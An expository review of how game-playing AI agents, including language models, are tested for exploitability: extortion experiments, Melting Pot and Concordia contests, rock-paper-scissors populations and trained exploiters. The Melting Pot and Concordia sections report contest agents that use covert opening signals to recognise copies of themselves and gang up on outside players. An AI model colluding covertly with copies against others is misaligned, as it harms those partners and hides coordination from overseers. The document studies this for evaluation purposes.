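In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two were extortioners, a strong one with χ = 3 and a mild one with χ = 1.5. The other two were generous, meaning they enforced a relationship between the two players' payoffs around the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 instead of the mutual-defection payoff. When cooperation was incomplete, the strong generous program scored three points below 3 for every point its partner scored below 3. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. They were paid for their points, and full cooperation would have earned them the most in all four conditions.

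The students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds with the generous programs but only 34.2% with the extortioners. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. With the extortioners, it went from 30.3% to 39.7%, which was not a statistically significant change. A third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one in thirty of those facing generous programs.

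The extortioners still earned more than the people they played, but the refusals reduced the extortioners' scores. The strong extortioner averaged 1.92 points a round, about half of the 3.73 it would have earned against a full cooperator. The strongly generous program averaged 2.37.

Hilbe and colleagues think concern for fairness explains the refusals better than slow learning does. Slow learning could explain some of them, because the extortionate programs were partly random and hard to figure out, but the generous programs were equally complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate. More than half of the students reported that equality had influenced their decisions.

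Other experiments with people had more mixed results. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reached the conclusion in their title, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for being competitive. Their partners often defected in response to extortion, even though this lowered their own payoffs, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

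### Language models against the same four programs

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested five open language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters against the four programs from the student experiment. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program.

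The study uses two measures. Regime discrimination is the model's cooperation rate with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortioners. The cooperation drop compares two situations in which the model has just cooperated:

cooperation drop = (cooperation rate after both cooperated) − (cooperation rate after only the model cooperated)

Tit-for-tat has a drop of 1, and Always Cooperate has a drop of 0. A negative drop means the model cooperates more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation.

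| Model | Type | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Reasoning average | | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Instruction-tuned average | | −0.03 | −0.07 |

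Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models tend towards "passive compliance", which makes them easy to exploit, while reasoning models focus too much on immediate payoffs. The averages fit this description better than the individual models do. Olmo is a reasoning model but barely distinguished between the programs, and it scored below Gemma on both measures. The instruction-tuned average combines two models with opposite signs, as only Llama responded to betrayal by cooperating more. Two models are also too few to show much about instruction-tuned models in general.

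The students' cooperation rates give a regime discrimination of about +0.34, close to the reasoning models' average. The comparison is rough because the students played twice as many rounds and did not know when the game would end, while the models' prompt stated the exact number of rounds.

An agent that scores higher on these measures doesn't necessarily earn more points. The next table gives the expected results for three simple strategies over 30 rounds, with regime discrimination calculated from the two strong programs only.

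| Agent | Points against the strong extortioner | Points against the strongly generous program | Regime discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Cooperate | 55 | 90 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32.5 | 90 | +0.93 |
| Always Defect | 30 | 69 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat scores almost perfectly on regime discrimination, but earns 22.5 points less than Always Cooperate against the extortioner. The extortioner earns 37.5 points against tit-for-tat and 113 against Always Cooperate. Regime discrimination therefore indicates whether an agent resists an unfair relationship, even when resisting earns it fewer points. Always Cooperate and Always Defect both score 0 on this measure, so testers also need to report cooperation rates.

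Qwen's written reasoning suggests why it often defected. In one round it estimated that its partner cooperated about half the time, calculated an expected 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, and defected. The arithmetic is correct for a single round, but it leaves out how defecting now affects the partner's later choices.

Jung and colleagues tried to correct this with a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. They tested it on only two models. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from +0.53 to +0.80, mainly because it cooperated more steadily with the generous programs, while its cooperation drop barely changed, from +0.93 to +0.91. On the same two measures, Llama moved from −0.12 to −0.10 and from −0.28 to −0.18. The paper's summary compares these results with the group averages, which overstates the reminder's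 effect on Qwen and makes Llama seem to get slightly worse, although Llama improved a little over its own baseline.

### Large models beside a small defector

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested all 12 ordered pairings of their four models. When the prompt asked only for an action, the larger models (32 to 72 billion parameters) cooperated with one another in all 50 rounds, as they had with copies of themselves. Every pairing with Llama-3-8B collapsed into mutual defection. The small model defected so consistently that it played almost like the Always Defect script.

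The larger models lost little before they stopped cooperating. The study measures how far play is from mutual defection on a scale from 0 to 2, and the mixed pairings averaged between 0.07 and 0.09. At that distance, a larger model can have cooperated in only about three of the 50 rounds on average, losing about 3 points. Asking the models to reason step by step made both patterns weaker and more variable.

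This is a better result than Llama-3.1-8B's in SODE, but the two studies differ in more than model size. A partner that always defects is easy to recognise, while an extortioner cooperates often enough to seem difficult but worthwhile. SODE also labelled the moves C and D, whereas Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the two words with "Circle" and "Square" in a neutral version of the same game, the larger models' cooperation with their copies fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 2% to 72%. A tester who used only the original wording would have concluded that the small model hardly ever cooperates.

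Prompt layout can also affect scripted tests. Ye and colleagues found that it affected GPT-5.2 less against fixed opponents than against a copy of itself, but for DeepSeek v3.2 the effect was about 9 percentage points larger against fixed opponents. Testers should therefore repeat a script with several wordings and layouts before treating the result as a property of the model.

### Frontier models and the limits of scripts

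The broadest scripted test of frontier models is still Affonso's, from April 2026. It included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each frontier model played each script only once per game. No comparable test of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Older results are a poor guide to these newer models, because cooperation can change sharply between versions. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, both smaller OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3 Flash models.

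The timing of cooperation can matter as much as the average rate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. That makes Claude a safer partner, but a partner who waits until the last round to defect can often take 5 points from it. A test against Always Defect would not reveal this, because Claude would usually have stopped cooperating long before the end.

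More generally, a script reveals only the weakness that its author had in mind. Consider an agent that defects only after two defections in a row. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers its retaliation, and over ten rounds earns 40 points to the agent's 15. Yet the agent looks careful against Always Defect, where it earns 8 points, 1 fewer than tit-for-tat, and it looks generous because it forgives a single defection. The tester will discover the weakness only by thinking of the alternating script or by using a partner that can find it.

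## Populations of unfamiliar partners

A tester who can't think of the right script can collect partners from other people or generate them with a training algorithm, then have the agent play with all of them. Researchers call the tested agent the focal agent and its partners the background population. A large population covers more kinds of behaviour than a few scripts. But the result is usually an average over partners, so it depends on which partners the tester included.

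### How Melting Pot builds a test

The best-known test of this kind is Melting Pot, a collection of simple video-game worlds that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Each test, or scenario, combines a substrate (the physical world, including its map, objects and rules) with a background population. Developers can train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population. The agents don't learn during the test, so they have to handle this unfamiliar population using only what they learned from playing with one another.

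The 2021 version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with 2 to 16 players each. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

Leibo and colleagues trained the background players, or bots, by reinforcement learning, which was less work than programming them all by hand. They rewarded each bot for particular events in the game, then joined the resulting behaviours with short pieces of code. One bot, for example, cleans a river only if other players are cleaning it. They watched each bot play 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejected it if it didn't behave as intended.

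The main score is the focal per-capita return:

focal per-capita return = (total return of all focal players) / (number of focal players)

In resident scenarios, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenarios test whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor scenarios, the focal agents are the minority and have to adapt to how the others behave. A third kind of scenario fills every position with copies of one agent to check what would happen if everyone behaved like it.

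In Melting Pot's larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, eight players in an arena collect items that stand for cooperating or defecting. When two players interact, their moves depend on the mix of items they hold. With the payoffs from the ten-round game, a player with three cooperation items and one defection item would earn 0.25 points against a player with only defection items, who would earn 4. Players can't see what others are holding, so they have to watch what a partner picks up.

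The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* lists a scenario in which the focal agents are residents of this arena and the visitors always defect. Suppose seven focal agents meet one visitor, and every pair plays a single round. If the focal agents cooperate with everyone, each earns 6 × 3 + 0 = 18, while the visitor earns 7 × 5 = 35. If they cooperate with one another but defect against the visitor, each earns 19 and the visitor earns 7. Defecting against the visitor therefore raises the focal score by only about 6%, although it reduces the visitor's earnings by 80%.

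The same weakness is much easier to see in a visitor scenario. A single focal agent among seven defectors earns 0 if it always cooperates and 7 if it defects. Averaging over both kinds of scenario partly hides this difference.

Reporting the background players' earnings would reveal the problem in resident scenarios too. Leibo and colleagues calculated background returns as a secondary measure, but left out resident scenarios because they have few background players. Their measure therefore omits the case in which one defector takes 35 points from a group of cooperators.

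### Training agents on the group's reward

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, using each algorithm in two ways. In one, each agent's reward was its own return. In the other, all the agents shared the reward, so each learned to raise the group's average. The agents that shared the reward scored worse on average in the test scenarios than agents trained on their own reward, although sharing the reward might seem like a good way to produce cooperative agents.

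The clearest examples come from Stag Hunt, in which cooperating gives the highest reward but only if the partner cooperates too, and Bach or Stravinsky, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. With two of the three algorithms, agents trained on shared reward did about as well in self-play as agents trained on individual reward. With unfamiliar partners, these shared-reward agents scored closer to an agent that moves at random. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned only to cooperate during training, which let defectors exploit them.

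Exploitation explains only part of the difference. When all agents get the same reward, each has trouble learning which of its own actions helped, and some become idle while others do the work. Individual reward can also fail. In Clean Up, fruit stops growing if the river gets too dirty, but a player who cleans the river has less time to eat. Only the agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random play in that game.

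Background players generally earned more alongside agents trained on shared reward. In Chicken they earned far more, but the gains were slightly less equal, probably because not every background player could find a cooperative agent to exploit. A tester who looked only at the background players' average earnings would have seen only a benefit.

### The 2023 contest and its winner

In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe a competition in which outside teams competed on these tests. More than 600 people took part. The contest used four substrates: the prisoner's dilemma arena, Clean Up, a farming game and a game about claiming territory. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then tested agents from 23 teams on 51 new scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission.

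The background players included unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and "grim reciprocators", which cooperate with a player until it has defected against them a set number of times, then always defect against it. An agent that always defected would do badly with grim reciprocators, and one that always cooperated would do badly with defectors. But defecting against unconditional cooperators always pays more, so the score gave agents no reason to cooperate with them.

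The organisers scaled the results so that 0 matched the worst score of earlier baseline algorithms and 1 matched the best, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of the entries. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, so they improved on the earlier baselines, but this does not show that they were close to the best possible play.

The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each substrate instead of training its agents. The rules included ways for the agents to recognise one another. In the territory game, each agent began with a fixed sequence of turning and firing a beam that claims walls. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent treated it as a stranger and attacked when it could. The contest organisers show a case where two focal agents eliminated the only background player and then divided the territory between them.

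Similarly, in Clean Up, the agents lined up along a wall to recognise one another before they divided the work. In one scenario with reciprocating partners, focal agents used this method to get a background player to start cleaning the river, then switched to eating. Another leading team wanted its agents to cooperate with one another in the prisoner's dilemma and defect against outsiders, but had trouble distinguishing the two groups.

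*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* had warned of this kind of coordination between copies. The winning agents were safe from many strangers because they didn't cooperate with them. But a partner that had learned the opening sequence they used as a signal could have passed as a teammate, and the contest included no such partner.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left background players with low returns, especially when the agents followed hand-written rules. The top two teams did very well on a few substrates and badly on others. The researchers concluded that ranking teams separately on each substrate and using several measures of welfare would have discouraged these strategies.

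### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

Agents in the next contest interacted in natural language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report its results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest used Concordia, a text simulation in which agents describe what they want to do and a program called the Game Master decides what happens. The five settings were haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and a reality show built around simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

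All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed only on the code and prompts around it. The 14 test scenarios were new to the teams. Most contained partners worth cooperating with, but the organisers included some uncooperative populations to check whether agents could adapt.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst to the best result theoretically possible in each scenario. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' simple "rational agent" baseline. The lowest scorers were typically weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which suggests that some agents could not respond effectively when others took advantage. The score isn't enough to confirm this, because agents also lose points by misunderstanding the task or failing to coordinate. Gemma 2 is also a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence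 of how current models would do.

The contest's final round shows more clearly how much the partners matter. In it, the five leading entries and the rational agent played with one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, which summarise wins and losses against the other agents in the same round. Ratings from different rounds aren't directly comparable, but the agents' rankings are.

| Agent | First-round rating (rank) | Final-round rating (rank) |
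| --- | --- | --- |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4) | 1561 (1) |
| fluffyagent | 1577 (2) | 1538 (2) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 1562 (5) | 1533 (3) |
| super_agent | 1566 (3) | 1476 (4) |
| Rational agent | 1477 (16) | 1459 (5) |
| MegaMind | 1588 (1) | 1433 (6) |

MegaMind ranked first in the first round but last in the final, below even the baseline. The winner of the final had ranked fourth in the first round. Some of this movement could be noise, because the top five entries were within 26 points in the first round. Under the standard Elo formula, that gives the top agent only about a 54% chance of beating the fifth. Three other ranking methods put MegaMind fourth in the final, but all three gave the same winner.

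The winning agent looked for common ground between the other agents while keeping track of its own expected profit. MegaMind chose from several "expert" personalities to counter whichever opponents it faced. It may have countered the organisers' partners better than the other finalists did, but Smith and colleagues didn't test this explanation. At least one team also designed its agents to detect and cooperate with copies of themselves, much as the winners of the previous contest had.

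### Learning only from recordings

*Molten Pot*, a 2026 benchmark built on Melting Pot, makes the problem harder by having agents learn only from about a terabyte of recorded play across five substrates and 47 scenarios. An agent can't try defecting to see how a partner reacts, so it has to infer this from the recordings.

The benchmark has three settings. In the easiest, the agent learns from one scenario and the background population stays the same. In the next, it learns from all of a substrate's scenarios together and has to work out which partners it is facing. In the hardest, its test partners differ in a specific way from those in the recordings. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, these differences include changes in players' roles and in how much defection a reciprocator will tolerate.

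An agent can lose many points when a new partner is less forgiving than the ones it learned from. Suppose it has learned that its partners forgive one defection but not two. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, it can defect once and then cooperate, for a total of 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 points. If it tries this with a partner that never forgives, it earns 5 points in the first round and at most 1 in each later round, or at most 14 in total. *Molten Pot* tested four standard algorithms for learning from recordings and found that all were clearly limited in learning robust social strategies this way.

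### Cooperation when the partner keeps changing

In the repeated games described so far, an agent could punish a defector because it would meet the same partner again. Agents in a large market may deal with a different partner each time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations in *CoopEval*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

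The six agents played four social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma; a three-player public goods game, in which each player can contribute to a shared benefit or leave that to the others; a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns; and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Tewolde and colleagues ran every possible match-up three times and told each agent to maximise its own points.

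The results are rescaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. When the agents played only once, the average was 0.072. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, it rose to 0.587. When the agents changed partners after every round but could see a new partner's last three rounds, it was 0.321. All six agents did worse with changing partners than with the same ones, and Gemini without reasoning fell the most, from 0.650 to 0.200.

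The average dropped to 0.227 in a version where agents could also see how their partner's previous partners had behaved, although this information should in theory help an agent distinguish a partner that defected for no good reason from one that was punishing a defector. Agents even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history.

These low scores mostly reflect a lack of cooperation rather than exploitation. If every agent defects, the score is 0, but no agent has exploited another. An individual score below 0 is a better sign of exploitation, because the agent is earning less than it would if everyone defected. In the one-round games, GPT-4o averaged −0.132. It still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models nearly always defected.

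Tewolde and colleagues also asked what would happen if users gradually switched to the agents that earned more. They modelled this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. Each agent starts with an equal share of the population, and its share then grows or shrinks according to how well it does against the current mix. In a common version of the method,

new share = old share × (agent's average payoff / population's average payoff)

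The following example applies this rule to three familiar strategies in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each begins with a third of the population.

| Strategy | Average payoff at the start | Final share | Average payoff at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Cooperate | 20.0 | 14% | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 23.0 | 86% | 30 |
| Always Defect | 24.7 | 0% | 19 |

Always Defect does best at first because it scores 50 points against each unconditional cooperator. As the cooperators' share of the population shrinks, it meets tit-for-tat and copies of itself more often and earns less. Tit-for-tat then takes over most of the population, and Always Defect falls from first place to last.

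The same kind of reversal occurred in *CoopEval*. In a version of the public goods game where players could agree on binding payments, Qwen ranked second-best in the equal population but second-worst after 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Overall, replicator dynamics helped cooperation when the same partners met repeatedly, raising the average from 0.587 to 0.992, but reduced the average from 0.072 to 0.021 in the one-round games.

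Agents that survive replicator dynamics with a high score may still be easy to exploit. In the three-strategy example, Always Cooperate and tit-for-tat behave identically once the defectors have disappeared, just as they do in self-play. Replicator dynamics changes only the shares of the agents already in the test, so it can't show what a new exploiter would do.

### Changing the mix of exploiters

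A tester can change which of two agents ranks higher by changing the exploiters they meet, even without evolution. The next example compares Always Cooperate with tit-for-tat over 30 rounds. Their partners are other tit-for-tat players, the strong extortioner from the earlier experiments and Always Defect.

| Partner or measure | Always Cooperate earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 90 | 90 |
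| Strong extortioner | 55 | 32.5 |
| Always Defect | 0 | 29 |
| Average with 60% tit-for-tat, 30% extortioners, 10% defectors | 70.5 | 66.7 |
| Average with 60% tit-for-tat, 10% extortioners, 30% defectors | 59.5 | 66.0 |
| Worst pairing | 0 | 29 |

Both populations contain 40% exploiters, but Always Cooperate wins in one and tit-for-tat wins in the other. Always Cooperate comes out ahead whenever there are more than about 1.3 extortioners for each defector. Each average is correct for its own population. If a tester doesn't know which partners the agent will meet after deployment, the ranking may reflect the choice of test partners more than differences between the agents.

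Adding more friendly partners makes the difference between the agents harder to see but doesn't change their ranking. With 98% tit-for-tat players, 1% extortioners and 1% defectors, both agents average about 88.8 points, even though Always Cooperate still loses everything when it meets a defector.

The worst pairing is the same in all three populations, so a tester should report its result beside the average. It shows how badly the agent could do if an exploiter sought it out, which might happen if pliable agents were profitable to find. The worst result can't replace the average, because ranking agents by it alone would again put Always Defect first, with a worst result of 30.

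### Forty-three bots and a zero-sum game

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) turned this combination of average and worst case into a benchmark in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent plays 1,000 throws against each of 43 bots, most from programming competitions in the early 2000s. Some bots always make the same move or follow a fixed sequence. The best ones are designed to predict their opponent's next move from its past moves and to be hard to predict themselves.

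Population return is the agent's average result against a bot picked at random. Within-population exploitability is the most that any single bot wins from the agent. The aggregate score subtracts the second number from the first:

aggregate score = population return − within-population exploitability

This formula works because the game is zero-sum. In the 30-round example, the partner that earns the most against tit-for-tat is another tit-for-tat player, so the same formula would rank the friendliest partner as the worst exploiter. For a social dilemma, a tester would have to use the agent's own lowest return instead.

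*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) added results for agents that had not trained against the 43 bots. In each of 20 iterations, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote playing programs to beat a mixture of its earlier ones. One version revised its programs one draft at a time, while another used AlphaEvolve, a system that generates and selects many variations in parallel. The paper also tested a language model, Gemma 3, that predicts the opponent's next move and plays the move that beats it.

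| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg (bot) | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| Iocainebot (bot) | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B predicting moves (2023) | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Shofar (bot) | 152.0 | 16.9 | 135.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B predicting moves (2026) | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Gemini programs, revised one draft at a time (2026) | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
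| Phasenbott (bot) | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Gemini programs, AlphaEvolve (2026) | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Neural networks trained against earlier networks (2026) | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

Phasenbott's average is 80 points higher than Shofar's, but it ranks lower overall because one bot beats it by 111.7 points. AlphaEvolve made the opposite trade-off with the Gemini programs, which became somewhat harder to exploit but much worse at beating weak bots. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the opponents, but the aggregate score gives average result and exploitability equal weight. None of the 2026 agents came close to Greenberg, which won its competition more than two decades earlier.

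The worst pairing is also more sensitive to chance than the average. A player that chooses every move at random can't be exploited in this game, yet Lanctot and colleagues measured its within-population exploitability at 9.31. The highest of 43 noisy results will usually be above zero by luck. A tester can reduce this problem by first identifying the worst partner, then measuring the loss against that partner again in fresh games.

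A more serious limitation is that the pool may not contain the agent's worst opponent. To check this, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight new learning agents against each bot and kept the best result. Across the 43 bots, the most damaging member of the pool won 316.1 points on average, about three-quarters of the 420.3 won by the best newly trained exploiter. Even the higher figure is a lower bound, since a better exploiter might win more.

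## Partners trained against a frozen agent

A tester can freeze an agent and train another program to find the strategy that profits most from it, without having to guess the agent's weakness in advance. This works for any agent that the tester can run many times. In the rock-paper-scissors tests, new learners trained against one bot won about a third more from it, on average, than the most damaging bot already in the pool did.

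### The procedure

1. Freeze the agent. Its parameters, instructions, tools and sampling settings stay the same throughout. It can still react within a game, as tit-for-tat does, but it learns nothing from one game to the next.
2. Choose the exploiter's reward. Paying the exploiter its own payoff produces a best responder. Paying it the negative of the agent's payoff produces a worst-case adversary.
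3. Train the exploiter over many games with the agent.
4. Repeat the training with other random starting points, other learning methods and each role in the game. Keep the exploiter that earns the most.
5. Stop the training and play fresh games between that exploiter and the agent. Report how much the exploiter earns above a named baseline, and what the agent earns.

Freezing the agent makes it much easier to train an exploiter. Because the agent's behavior is fixed, the exploiter can treat it as part of the environment and learn with ordinary single-agent methods. The exploiter doesn't have to be a trained network. A tester can instead search for a prompt that makes a language model bargain profitably against the frozen agent. An agent that keeps learning has a further weakness, because a partner can steer what it learns.

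The result is a lower bound on exploitability because the best possible partner earns at least as much as any partner the tester has found:

exploitability ≥ (the exploiter's average payoff) − (the baseline)

Tit-for-tat shows how this bound can be too low. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a copy of tit-for-tat earns 30 points when paired with it. Suppose one exploiter learns to defect in every round and earns 14, while another learns to cooperate in every round and earns 30. The better of the two gains nothing over the copy, so the tester reports a bound of zero. The true figure is 2, because a partner that defects only in the last round earns 32. More training can raise the bound, but failing to find a better exploiter does not prove that none exists.

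Strictly, the bound holds for the exploiter's true average payoff, which is why the last step uses fresh games.

The agent's own return against a trained partner is an upper limit on its worst-case return, since some other partner might do more damage. But it may be far from what the agent would earn against a perfect best responder. For example, tit-for-tat earns 9 points against the exploiter that only defects and 27 against the true best responder.

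### An opponent fitted to recorded choices

The simplest exploiter needs only a record of the agent's choices. Foster (2026) built one in *Do Language Models Mix?* for a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The table gives the payoffs in multiples of a base prize, listing Row's payoff first. The prize k was 2, 4 or 8.

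| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column gets 2 − p from Left and 1 + p from Right. When p is one half, both options give Column 1.5, so Column can't gain by predicting Row. Row should therefore play Top half the time, however large k is.

With k at 8 and reasoning switched on, the six models that Foster tested pursued the large prize by playing Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies. A Column player who always answers with Right then earns at least 1.95, which is 30% more than Column's equilibrium payoff of 1.5. The model loses more than its opponent gains, because a Row player who always plays Top against Right earns 1, compared with an equilibrium payoff of 1.875.

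To keep luck from inflating these gains, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, then used one half to choose the opponent's best fixed action and the other to calculate its earnings. In ten flips of a fair coin, the more common side comes up about 6.2 times on average, so a Column player fitted to ten replies and scored on the same ten would appear to gain about 8% from a perfectly random Row player.

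Foster also repeated the game with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, which the models could use or ignore. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game. The last column gives the most that an opponent who knew the model's exact probabilities might gain, allowing for sampling error.

| Model | Gain without randomiser | Gain with randomiser | Upper limit for an informed opponent, with randomiser |
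| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 15.5% |

Nemotron did so badly partly because, as Column, it nearly always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. At k = 8 it should have played Left 12.5% of the time, but it played Left in 46.9% of replies. A Row player who always played Top would average 1 + 7 × 0.469 = 4.28, compared with 1.875 in equilibrium.

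The randomiser was optional and helped only when a model used it. Haiku used it in almost every game and Luna a little less often, and the opponent's gain against each was no longer distinguishable from zero. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when k was 2 but only 7% when k was larger, and it remained exploitable. In every reply that Foster read closely, Gemma worked out the correct probabilities but then reasoned its way to a single choice.

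Haiku's row, for example, gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The fitted opponent made no profit, but the data don't rule out a 14% gain for a better-informed one.

These models made one-off choices for imaginary money, with no opponent playing against them. The study therefore measures how predictable they are, but doesn't test whether an adaptive opponent would learn to profit from them. Without the randomiser, two replies by the same model to the same Row prompt agreed at least 83% of the time in almost every case, so a weakness that an opponent found in one copy would usually be present in another and could be exploited there.

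### Approximate exploitability

Most games have too many situations for a single fixed reply to be enough. In small games, a tester can still calculate the exact best response. Li and colleagues do this with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. For larger games, Timbers and colleagues proposed approximate exploitability, which replaces the exact best response with one learned through search and reinforcement learning.

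Before each move, the exploiter simulates many ways the game could continue. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is ahead in the positions the search reaches. Training the network on the search results and final scores improves later searches. If the agent holds hidden cards, the exploiter uses the agent's strategy to work out which cards would have led it to act as it did. This requires access to the agent's move probabilities, which an ordinary opponent wouldn't have.

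Timbers and colleagues checked the method on simple poker strategies whose exact exploitability was known. They also ran an older poker method, which looks only a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call every bet. The figures are NashConv values, in units of poker's standard forced bet.

| Agent | Exact value | Learned exploiter | Older poker method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
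| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned exploiter missed almost a third of what it could have won from the agent that always calls, and the older method missed more than a third of what it could have won from the random player. For each agent, the better of the two results was within about 1% of the exact value, which is a strong argument for trying several kinds of exploiter.

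In chess, the exploiter learned to beat an AlphaZero-style program saved early in training but failed against later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it failed because it started from random play and had no wins to learn from. If so, an exploiter that started from stronger play might have found a weakness.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. In Leduc, the small poker game, learning the response took 150 seconds, while calculating it exactly took 30 millionths of a second.

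A more recent example comes from Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how many times a digit appears across all hands. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly through self-play and then trained a separate exploiter for each seat at the table. In the three-player game, the exploiters won about 1 unit a round from a barely trained Solly but only about 0.25 from later versions, which were therefore still somewhat exploitable. An exploiter with layers four times as large did no better, so network size was probably not the limiting factor, though a different learning method might still find more to exploit.

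Solly also played against experienced humans, some of whom had played for thousands of dollars on Wall Street. In the two-player game, it lost an average of $4 per 100 hands to them and $12 to its exploiter. The human result came from only 100 hands and had a standard error of $10, so it is weak evidence that the exploiter was better than the humans, and a match of that length can reveal little about exploitability.

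### Superhuman Go programs

Timbers and colleagues had more success in Go, where their exploiter learned to beat a strong program almost every time. Giving the program more time to search made the exploit take longer to find but didn't prevent it. The exploit relied on a difference between human and computer scoring. Before counting the score, human players remove stones that are certain to be captured, but most computer versions of Go do not. The exploiter kept playing until the board was nearly full. The program, which rated its position as winning, then passed and ended the game in a position that the computer scored as a loss. Human players would have counted most of these games as wins for the program.

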